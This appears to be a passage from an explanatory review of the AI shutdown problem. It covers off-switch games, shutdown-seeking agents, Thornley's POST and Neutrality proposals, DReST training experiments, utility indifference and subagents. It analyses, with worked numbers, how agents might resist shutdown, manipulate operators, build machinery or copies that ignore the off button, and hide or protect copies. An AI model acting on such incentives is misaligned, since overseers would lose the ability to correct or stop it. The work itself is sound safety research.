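Continuing is now worth about −73, so the agent prefers shutdown. The First Theorem still applies, but it now predicts that the agent will choose Cause.

This agent also has no reason to prevent people from making the request. If it shuts down when asked and otherwise continues, its expected utility is 0.98901 × 10 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 9.79, which is more than the 8.99 it would expect if nobody could warn it. These results depend on the agent assigning the catastrophe a utility of −1,000. If it regarded the catastrophe as no worse than ordinary work, the request would give it no reason to shut down.

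Thorstad takes the argument about beliefs from work on AI systems that try to satisfy human preferences while still learning them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can switch itself off, let a human switch it off, or prevent the human from doing so. The robot has a positive incentive to let the human switch it off if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain in this way.

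That uncertainty may not be enough if the AI knows things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in optimal play, an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human it is helping is perfectly rational. The AI can reasonably conclude that the human would press the button only because they lack information. Limited communication between the two can even make the AI defer less often. A shutdown request is itself limited communication, so it won't always persuade a well-informed agent, even one that shares people's goals.

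A request also changes the trajectories themselves. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, even if everything afterward is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training about buttons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly makes the instruction part of a formal game. The human's message includes whether the robot should shut down, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that the robot never causes its own shutdown when instructed to keep running.

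An agent's respect for shutdown requests gives weaker protection before anyone has made one. Suppose an agent would never disobey a request but still values continued work at 10 and shutdown at 0. It does better if nobody asks it to shut down, so it has a reason to keep people from becoming worried. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires the agent not to prevent requests, but in his enriched model people speak first, so the agent has no chance to influence whether they ask.

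### What would decide between them?

Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants assurance that a powerful agent won't interfere with the button, and he can't have it if there is a plausible way for training to fail. Thorstad asks whether the theorems support the claim that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe, which requires more than showing that it could. He replies to Thornley that designers would need to train a specific aversion to manipulating buttons only if agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. He says imperfect alignment doesn't imply such extreme dispositions.

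Thorstad and Thornley disagree about how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. In discussing a different theorem, Thorstad argues that current models learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. Experimenters could test this for button manipulation by training an agent against some methods, such as blocking access, and then offering it others, such as persuasion or a decoy. If the agent avoided the new methods as reliably as the old ones, Thornley's worry about a list of separate aversions would be much weaker. Experimenters could also test the strength of the aversion by raising the value of continued work far beyond anything in training.

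A further test would compare agents before and after a clear request. If Thorstad is right, a genuine request with a good reason should remove most resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven language models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of shutdown requests, depending on the setting, and that some failures came after a model had verified the request. The low rates favour Thorstad, but the tests measured responses to requests during ordinary computing tasks, not whether an agent would act in advance to keep people from making one.

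### Agents that want to be shut down

The First Theorem predicts that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building such an agent, with shutdown as its only final goal. Designers would put obstacles between the agent and shutdown. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in exchange for useful work. The agent would do the work unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the button also works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

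Goldstein and Robinson see two other advantages. Shutdown is an easier goal to define and reward than human flourishing, and it gives the agent less reason to keep gathering resources after it has succeeded. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep making and counting more, whereas an agent that has shut down can't keep checking.

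Soares and colleagues object that such an agent would manipulate or frighten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this objection would be decisive only if nobody could design suitable obstacles. In their example, an agent meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get itself switched off. The designers can start a new version and respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which first reduces the agent's computing power until it can barely act. Drawing cute animals would then be the more effective way for the agent to reach its goal.

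This reply depends on the first failures being mild enough for people to learn from. An agent that can do serious harm but can't open the safe might not give them a second attempt. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* tries to address this problem by giving agents that can manipulate people a way to reach the button. The designers could set puzzles about other minds that are easier than manipulating a real person, or arrange for a single visit to a certain website to shut the agent down. An agent that could talk someone into visiting the site would then have no need to threaten anyone. The paper concedes that designers may misjudge which abilities will let an agent reach the button. It also warns that after an unexpected shutdown, people may make the button harder to reach and restart the system.

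## Do incomplete preferences remove the motive to resist shutdown?

Thornley's Second and Third Theorems apply only to agents with complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when they shut down.

### Two ways to lack a preference

Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks that option when both are available. If it sometimes picks each, it lacks a preference between them.

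His example is a customer at an ice-cream shop. On Monday the shop has pistachio and plain mint, and the customer might pick either. On Tuesday it has pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and again he might pick either. On Wednesday it has only the two mints, and he always picks the one with chips. No utility function fits all three days, because pistachio would need the same utility as each of the mints, yet mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

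The customer has a gap in his preferences, which is different from being indifferent. Thornley illustrates indifference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either envelope makes people prefer it. A gap remains even if one option improves slightly. Someone torn between becoming an accountant and a clown would probably still be torn if one job paid slightly more.

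Incomplete preferences let an agent avoid the conclusion of the Second Theorem. The fact-discovering agent could lack a preference in at most 6 of its 36 pairs of short and long lives if its preferences were complete, but in all 36 if they were incomplete.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. This gap persists however much better or worse one of the trajectories becomes, whereas the ice-cream customer would choose pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. A POST-agent that cares about paperclips prefers five to four when the trajectories are the same length, but it might pick either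 a short trajectory with no paperclips or a long one with a million.

This seems to imply that a POST-agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that capable agents don't choose between definite lengths. Resisting might lower the chance of shutdown at the next step from 99% to 1%, but early and late shutdown both remain possible. He argues that a competent agent never rules out any length. If it gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could raise that probability. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length occurred and gain nothing otherwise.

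He therefore calls two lotteries "same-length" if the same lengths are possible under both, even if the odds of each length differ. The agent can have preferences between such lotteries, so it need not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown.

Thornley next shows that the agent has no preferences between any other lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, he needs only the assumption that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. POST rules out preferences between results of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between these lotteries.

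Lotteries that share only some lengths of life are a harder case. In the table, the three states are equally likely, and each entry gives the money the agent makes and how long it lives.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
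| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

An agent might prefer A to B because A gives a better result in two states and the agent has no preference between the results in the third. By the same rule, it would prefer B to C, and so on down to F, which it would prefer to A, so its preferences would form a circle. Thornley assumes that competent agents don't have circular preferences, and that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have clear ones like these. It follows that a competent agent has no preferences between such lotteries. The table covers agents that require an advantage in two-thirds of cases, and larger tables cover stricter agents.

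### Why the agent won't pay to change the odds

Thornley next assumes that if an agent lacks a preference between several results, it prefers not to give anything up to make some of them more likely than others. The ice-cream shop illustrates this too. Suppose the shop gives away a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours on the wheel would decline to pay a dollar to make one of them more likely.

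He expects ordinary training to produce this habit. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot doesn't mind which of two identical cups it receives, but bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely. The bribe wastes its user's money, so training will discourage it.

Together these assumptions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, suppose two lotteries allow the same lengths. If the agent likes the first at least as much as the second given each length, and prefers the first given at least one length, it always chooses the first.

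For example, suppose an agent can leave its button alone or resist shutdown at a cost of 1 unit of utility:

| | Value of a short life | Value of a long life | Chance of early shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Resist | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting has an expected value of 8.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives it 4 rather than 3 if shutdown comes early, and 10 rather than 9 if it comes later, so it leaves the button alone. The chance of early shutdown plays no part in the comparison, so the agent would make the same choice even if resisting cut that chance to one in a million. It also won't accept a lower value to bring about an early shutdown.

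Thornley acknowledges that this kind of reasoning can go badly wrong. In an example he takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you return to a smashed windshield or an intact one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes him much less likely to smash the windshield. The reasoning fails here because you prefer paying $10 and having an intact windshield to paying nothing and having a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference for a long life worth 9 over a short one worth 4, so by its own standards it makes no mistake in reasoning this way.

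### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option an agent should choose when one is better in a short life and the other in a long one. Thornley's example is an agent that makes money for its user. "Exploit" earns $1 now and nothing later, while "Invest" earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. Exploit is therefore better in a short life and Invest in a long one. A useful agent has to be able to make such choices.

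Neutrality+ extends Neutrality to cover them. The agent chooses the lottery X with the highest

sum over all possible lengths l of u_l(X_l).

Here X_l is what lottery X offers given a life of length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its action, but Neutrality+ leaves it out. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the button example, leaving the button alone scores 14 and resisting scores 12.

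The sum requires a common scale for lives of different lengths, which POST alone doesn't provide. Thornley sets this scale with a pair of gambles, an idea he takes from Frank Ramsey. One gives even chances of $1 in a short life and $0 in a long one, and the other gives even chances of $0 in a short life and $1 in a long one. If designers train the agent to be indifferent between these gambles, it values a dollar equally in both lives. If they instead train it to value a dollar in a short life as much as 50 cents in a long one, it acts as if a short life were half as likely as a long one.

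The derivation of Neutrality+ adds three assumptions. Among lotteries of any single length, the agent obeys the standard axioms of expected utility. Its preferences are transitive. If it is indifferent between two lotteries with the same odds over lengths, mixing both with a third lottery leaves it indifferent. The proof then trades utility between lengths until Neutrality applies. With Invest and Exploit, it goes as follows:

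1. Invest is worth 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to an even gamble worth 0 and 2.8.
2. The agent is indifferent between that gamble and one worth 1.4 in each life, because the same 1.4 units have only moved from one length to the other.
3. Exploit is worth 1 in each life. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the gamble worth 1.4 in each.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

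A neutral+ agent therefore behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't change the odds of shutdown, though its actual beliefs can be accurate. This resembles the earlier suggestion of giving fixed weights to the pressed and unpressed cases. Both let the agent turn down bad bets that the repaired indifferent agent would accept.

However, the weights don't change with the evidence. Suppose designers give early shutdown a weight of 0.01, and the users then announce that they will almost certainly switch the agent off tonight. If the real probability of early shutdown is 0.99, Exploit earns $1 on average and Invest earns $0.03. The agent still uses the original weights, scoring Exploit at 1 and Invest at 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, so it invests.

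### When resisting costs nothing

Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting has some downside for the agent. For every way of resisting, the agent must have a way of allowing shutdown that it likes at least as much given each length and prefers given at least one length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. Designers can add to the downside by giving the agent an aversion to resisting. Even a weak and patchy aversion, which would not be a safeguard by itself, makes resisting slightly worse for the agent at each length.

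One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Neutrality doesn't require the agent to move the factory, since moving it would reduce output. The indifferent agent that uses its button for spare parts has the same fault. Thornley recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms, because the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. This seems a good answer to accidental blocking, since the agent has no reason to look for the other mechanisms.

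The definition of shutdown creates another exception. Thornley wants a neutral robot to look after itself, so he counts only a specific signal as shutdown. He imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that knows the signal will arrive at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 units or being hit by a car and earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns 3. Being hit doesn't count as shutdown, so both lives have the same length. The robot can therefore compare them, and it waits. But the same reasoning applies when a person unplugs the robot without sending the signal. The robot treats this as an injury and will give up some reward to avoid it, so people can count on its cooperation only when they shut it down by a method that the designers included in the definition.

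### Moving bad outcomes into another length

A neutral+ agent ignores how likely each length of life is, but it can still influence which outcomes occur at each length. If it moves bad outcomes out of the long lives, the average long life improves. Thornley accepts that this gives neutral+ agents a motive to manage the news, as the corrected agent did when it built an arm to press its button on tails.

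In his example, an agent receives good or bad news at the first step and earns $1 at each of the first two steps either way. After bad news, it will earn nothing at the third step and shut down at the fourth. After good news, people will probably shut it down at the third step, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf after good news. The last column below adds a different device, which causes an early shutdown in 80% of bad-news cases.

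| | Don't interfere | Resist after good news | Cause shutdown after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, short life, $2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bad news, long life, $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Good news, short life, $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Good news, long life, $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average short life | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Average long life | $2.50 | $3.33 | $3.50 |

Both devices raise the average payoff of long lives and leave the average payoff of short lives at $2. If the devices are free, the agent prefers using either one to not interfering. The second device makes the agent no money, and raises the long-life average only by turning most of the low-paying long lives into short ones.

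Thornley gives several reasons to expect this to cause little trouble in practice. Like the corrected agent, a neutral agent can manage the news only by committing in advance. Once the news has arrived, it again allows shutdown if resisting has any downside.

Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent loses $1 in a short life and $1 in a long one, which outweighs the gain of $0.83 in the average long life. The break-even price is about $0.42. But the gain grows with the stakes, so a fixed price won't deter an agent with enough to gain. If good news were worth $300 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $41.67 for the robot.

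He next argues that the agent won't hide what it is doing. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance that people shut it down at once, or openly for $0.50, with a 99% chance. A neutral agent chooses the open method because it is cheaper and the agent ignores the chance of immediate shutdown. People can then notice and stop it. This is probably his best reply, since the same disregard for odds that creates the motive also makes the agent careless about being caught. The reply works as long as secrecy brings no benefit within a given length. If people might dismantle the robot and leave the agent running, the agent has a reason to hide it, though people who found such a robot would probably shut the agent down too.

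If a secret commitment is also the easiest to make, Thornley expects it to be fairly harmless. The agent would arrange to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best, and would gain little by also arranging to resist shutdown after the best news. Such an agent is safe in most cases but not very useful. The other cases may be the ones people care about most, because the best news for a badly aligned agent could be that it has escaped human control.

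A related problem can arise without any commitment. Suppose allowing shutdown gives the agent 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one, while resisting gives 0 in a short life and 10 in a long one. Resisting gives more in the long life because surviving by resisting is evidence that the agent is powerful, and a powerful agent can make more paperclips. Thornley notes that Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. If paperclips count equally in both lives, Neutrality+ settles it in favour of resisting, which gives a total of 10 paperclips across the two lives, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown.

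Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his numbers, a feeble attempt yields 0 and 11, but it raises the chance of surviving only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects favorable evidence about people's intentions to matter more. If the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, this suggests that they will let it pursue its goals. Both effects fade as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of people's intentions, while the downside of resisting remains.

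These problems arise because Neutrality+ depends on what is true in the cases where shutdown comes late. The do(·) repair to utility indifference would make it depend instead on what would happen if something outside the situation delayed shutdown. Good and bad news would then be equally likely at every trajectory length, so neither device would help. Thornley's derivation can't express this repair because it uses lotteries, which list how likely each trajectory is but not what causes it.

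### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Armstrong's designs specify a utility function but not how to give it to a trained agent. Thornley considers POST's training method an advantage. Because an agent that reliably chooses one option counts as preferring it, designers have to train the agent to choose unreliably between trajectories of different lengths. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make choices reliable, because in its standard environments there is always a deterministic policy that earns the maximum reward.

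*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which lowers the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds and can choose a short or a long life in each. It earns 1 point for collecting everything available in a life of that length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier round in which it chose the same length. If it always chooses the long life, it earns about 6.5 points. If it chooses each length with a probability of one half, it earns about 8.0 on average. The agent must not be able to tell what it chose in earlier rounds, or it could alternate between the two lengths and earn about 8.2. Without that information, the best it can do is choose each length with equal probability.

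Cullen and colleagues score agents on two measures. As Thorstad sets them out, they are

Neutrality = −(sum over lengths of P(l) × log₂ P(l)),

Usefulness = sum over lengths of P(l) × (expected coins given l ÷ most coins one can expect given l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to a life of length l. As a score, Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, which is different from the condition of the same name in Thornley's proof. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as much as possible at every length it chooses. If it splits its choices evenly, collects everything in its long lives and collects half of what it could in its short ones, its Usefulness is 0.75.

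According to Thornley, a first test of the method on simple reinforcement learning agents suggested that it is promising. He and four colleagues published the test as *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues later tested the method on deep reinforcement learning agents and large language models. Their deep reinforcement learning agents collect coins in small grids with walls and can step on a button that postpones shutdown.

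In the test grids, agents trained with DReST scored higher on Usefulness than agents trained in the default way, by 11% with the learning algorithm PPO and 18% with A2C. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both Usefulness and Neutrality.

A further test comes closer to the shutdown problem. Cullen and colleagues gave the language models situations unlike those in training, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened:

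| | Qwen, default | Qwen, DReST | Llama, default | Llama, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training carried over to a choice it hadn't covered, which is encouraging. But an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never accept such a loss, and these models still did so between a fifth and a third of the time. Thornley expects competent agents to refuse such trades by default, but models of this kind don't yet do so reliably. One possible cause is that training a model to choose at random between lengths also makes it more random in choices where it should be consistent. If so, having the model always take its most likely option could partly fix this. The second row shows that it would then have influenced shutdown on almost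 none of these prompts.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work whenever a longer life would be useful. He compares a neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will wish he had kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

In Thorstad's example, an agent on a grid lives for two steps, or five if it presses a button. A standard agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained with DReST chooses each length half the time. Both have perfect Usefulness, as Cullen and colleagues measure it, because each collects as much as possible in the time it has. If a short life allows one coin, the standard agent averages 2 coins and the DReST agent 1.5. If a long life allows 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. Thorstad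 notes that the loss has no upper limit, and that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

A neutral agent can forgo almost all the coins it could expect to earn when it has to pay to extend its life. Suppose it holds 1 coin and will earn 1,000 more if it survives. Giving up its coin would raise its chance of survival from 1% to 99%. It would end up with an average of 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 coins if it keeps the coin, and 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 if it gives the coin up. The agent still keeps the coin, because doing so leaves it with one more coin whether its life is short or long.

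The best reply is that the designers intended this refusal. They don't want the agent to decide how long it runs, and people who want the other 1,000 coins can leave it on. A neutral agent also doesn't have to choose its lifespan at random in ordinary use. On Thornley's account, it then chooses between lotteries over the same possible lifespans, so it can have definite preferences between them, make long-term investments and protect itself from accidents.

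This reply is convincing when the agent can gain only by running longer. It is weaker when the agent's ordinary conduct affects whether people keep it running. Thornley himself gives an example in which an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. The probability that people shut it down early is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Working honestly is therefore worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = $100 on average, and stealing is worth 2 + 0.01 × 100 = $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing yields one more dollar whether or not people shut it down early.

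An agent that wanted to stay on would have worked honestly, if only to avoid being shut down. The same motive could lead it to hide a theft, and Neutrality removes the motive altogether. Thornley answers that people can shut the thief down and retrain it to care about the law. If that lowers the value of the theft from 2 to 0, the agent works. He argues that designers then need to get only POST right the first time and can correct everything else as faults appear. This assumes that the first theft does limited harm, but an agent that doesn't mind being shut down for what it does could also do something irreversible.

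Thorstad concludes that whether this loss of performance is worth accepting depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist shutdown. He thinks existing arguments don't settle that question. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting. But developers would have to train it in before they knew whether the first two had worked, so even an agent that would never have resisted shutdown would lose performance.

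## Will a shutdownable agent build subagents that cannot be shut down?

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still leave other programs running. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run a building site, and the agent writes control software for the cranes and starts several copies of itself to order materials. If someone switches off the original agent, the cranes keep moving and the copies keep ordering steel.

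The formal model in *Human Control* allows for this by treating the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables. According to the paper, an agent that shuts down properly stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to its user.

An agent may build subagents that cannot be shut down even if it has no wish to outlast its own shutdown. A subagent that obeys the shutdown button needs a way to receive the signal, a safe way to stop halfway through a task, and tests of both. These take time and computing power, so the agent can often save a little of each by leaving them out.

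### Machinery that ignores the button

In the earlier example, the agent built disobedient helper programs because the simple U_S checked only the agent's own last action. Soares and colleagues show that making U_S check the helpers too doesn't solve this for an agent with the correction term.

They imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this extra work lowers U_N by 0.01, and that U_S is 0 if everything stops after a press and −1,000 if the machinery keeps running.

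| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |
| Expected utility | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent builds machinery that does not respond to the shutdown button. If someone presses the button, the agent loses 1,000 units of U_S, but the correction term offsets this loss.

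Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues generalises this. Here v_N(a) is the expected U_N if the agent takes first action a and nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) is the expected U_S if somebody does. The agent prefers action a to action b if v_N(a) is even slightly higher than v_N(b), however much lower v_S(a) is than v_S(b).

The proof follows from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent's expected utility for a is v_N(a). This is ε higher than v_N(b), and δ has no effect because the shutdown utility cancels out. The same calculation applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

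Soares and colleagues think this fault is harder to repair than managing the news, because the refund is central to the method. The penalty that removes the agent's reason to cause a press also cancels any utility it would lose by damaging its own ability to shut down. Planning under do(no press) doesn't help, because the agent then ranks its first actions by U_N alone.

They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads to bad gambles. They don't explain how it avoids the failure. The formula he published in 2015 also subtracts the expected value of the new utility function, so the refund seems to apply there too.

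### How much should obedience cost?

Under Theorem 6, the fourth desideratum, obedient subagents, conflicts with the fifth, maximising U_N in all other respects. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will take the extra 0.01. Designers therefore have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its subagents obedient. Soares and colleagues leave this open.

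They do rule out requiring an agent to use whatever resources it takes to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Such an agent might spend a large share of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Human Control* proves that utility indifference can produce an agent with three properties: people ask it to shut down whenever they would be better off if it did, it and its subagents stop whenever people ask, and stopping does no net harm. The proof explicitly assumes that the agent can still obey a shutdown request after whatever it first does in pursuit of its normal work. This assumption excludes the subagent problem, since the construction agent violates it as soon as it installs its software.

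The paper compares this design with causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

This is the weighted sum from the discussion of bad bets, with equal weights and no refund. Machinery that stops scores 10 + 0 = 10, and machinery that ignores the button scores 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99, so the agent builds machinery that stops. The proof for this design requires that some course of action keeps the agent able to obey, but not that every attractive first action does. It still assumes that the agent leaves people able to judge when they need a shutdown and that stopping does no net harm.

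The proof also requires a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. It sets the penalty above twice the greatest value of the agent's normal work, divided by the smallest chance of failure among the plans that might fail. Suppose the work is worth at most 10, and the most reliable of these plans has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving something running. The penalty then has to exceed

2 × 10 ÷ 0.000001 = 20 million.

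With such a penalty, an agent would give up all 10 units of work to reduce the chance of failure from one in a million to one in two million, which is the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about. A smaller penalty avoids this, but the agent will then risk creating an unstoppable subagent if the saving is large enough. Aran Nayebi has since proved a separate result for agents that spawn copies of themselves.

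Even if every subagent obeys the button, people may not press it when they should. In an example from an appendix to *Human Control*, an AI system can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request a shutdown. The operator wants a shutdown half the time and, without manipulation, requests one in exactly those cases. After manipulation, the operator may want a shutdown but not request one.

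Manipulation slightly increases the system's normal reward, so both the utility-indifferent and the causally indifferent versions manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they receive. The operator's utility is −4 when they want a shutdown but don't request it, and averages −0.25 overall, below the 0 they would get if the system always shut down. An agent could also leave the manipulation to a helper. The helper might stop as soon as anyone pressed the button, but its manipulation would make people less likely to press it.

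### What an interruption leaves running

Safe interruptibility has no shutdown utility that could penalise a running subagent. An interruption overrides only the agent's own actions. Any machine the agent has already started is part of the environment, and the learning algorithm receives that machine's effects as observations and rewards.

Suppose the warehouse robot can either sort boxes itself, for a reward of 0.6 per step, or leave the job to an automatic cart, for a reward of 0.5 per step. The cart has no connection to the robot's remote control. People interrupt the robot half the time, and it can't sort boxes while interrupted. A learner that takes interruptions into account uses the cart, because sorting the boxes itself would average only 0.3 per step. A safely interruptible learner sorts the boxes itself, because it compares the two rewards as if it would never be interrupted.

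Safe interruptibility therefore removes the motive to build subagents that keep earning reward during interruptions, but an agent may still build a subagent because it earns more reward even without interruptions. If the cart earns 0.7, both learners use it, and pressing the button then stops an idle robot while the cart carries on. This still meets the theorem's standard, because the robot has found the best policy for a world without interruptions.

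Operators could partly fix this by having the robot send every cart a stop command during an interruption. This would stop the carts that accept such commands, as long as the robot can still reach them.

### When the unstoppable helper is cheaper

POST by itself gives no guarantees about subagents either, as Thornley says in answer to a question on a forum. A POST-agent will create them if doing so looks good enough given each possible length of life.

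The construction example shows how little it takes. Suppose machinery that stops costs the agent 0.1 units more than machinery that ignores the button, whether the agent's own life is short or long:

| | Value of a short life | Value of a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery that stops | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Machinery that ignores the button | 4 | 10 |

If both options allow the same lengths of life, Neutrality requires the agent to choose the machinery that ignores the button, because that option is better given each length. This holds whatever the size of the saving, as in Theorem 6, and however likely people are to react by shutting the agent down early.

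Thornley's proof that neutral agents allow shutdown doesn't cover the building of subagents. It assumes that resisting has some downside for the agent, usually because it uses resources. With subagents, however, obedience may use resources instead.

POST does have one advantage over utility indifference. Thornley notes that Armstrong's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. A neutral+ agent can have such an incentive, because nothing compensates it for a loss in either its short or its long lives. Suppose designers train it to treat unstoppable machinery as a loss of 1,000 in a short life. Machinery that stops then scores 3.9 + 9.9 = 13.8, and machinery that ignores the button scores 4 − 1,000 + 10 = −986, so the agent builds machinery that stops. But it does so only because the designers gave it the right preference about subagents, and Thornley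 intends POST for cases in which they fail to do that.

### Copies that protect one another

Thornley gives several reasons to expect less trouble in practice. One is that an AI agent can copy itself exactly by copying its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, so they won't give anything up to resist their own shutdown.

A neutral copy of an agent has no reason to avoid the shutdown signal, but people still have to find it, and it has no reason to tell them where it is running. If an agent starts a thousand copies in an afternoon, its overseers have a thousand more programs to locate and switch off.

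Copies of a neutral agent also don't have to be neutral about one another's shutdown. POST removes an agent's preferences about the length of its own life, but it allows preferences about another agent's shutdown because that can happen during a life of any length. Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit to keep people from switching off its copy, which would then produce 2 more units for the agent if the agent's life is short and 5 more if it is long. Protecting the copy gains the agent 1 unit in a short life and 4 in a long one, so Neutrality requires the agent to protect it. The copy may have the same reason to protect the original.

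Designers could try to prevent this by using a single signal to shut down the agent and all its copies. Blocking the signal for one would then block it for all, and a neutral agent won't give up resources to delay its own shutdown. This works only if the agent can't disconnect a copy from the shared signal.

### Altered copies and ordinary programs

Thornley also argues that making a capable copy that isn't neutral would be hard. The agent would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, which would probably require a training process. It would also have to align the new agent with its own goals. He expects it to be much easier for people to watch for and train against the making of such copies than against every possible kind of resistance to shutdown.

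A neutral agent could gain a lot from such a copy. In the earlier coin example, a neutral agent refused to pay 1 coin to survive and averaged 11 coins, when it would have averaged 990 by paying. If a helper is in that position, its creator prefers that it pay, because the helper's survival isn't the creator's own. Suppose the extra 979 coins arrive only if the creator has a long life, and the creator values coins equally in short and long lives. Under Neutrality+, the creator would pay up to about 489 coins to have the helper altered.

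The difficulty of the alteration depends on the agent's abilities. Cullen and colleagues trained language models to be more neutral. An agent with access to its own parameters and enough computing power might reverse this training in a copy, especially since ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make choices reliable. An agent more capable than its overseers may also be better than they are at making a new agent do what its creator wants. Thornley's argument is more convincing for an agent that can't be confident of controlling what it creates.

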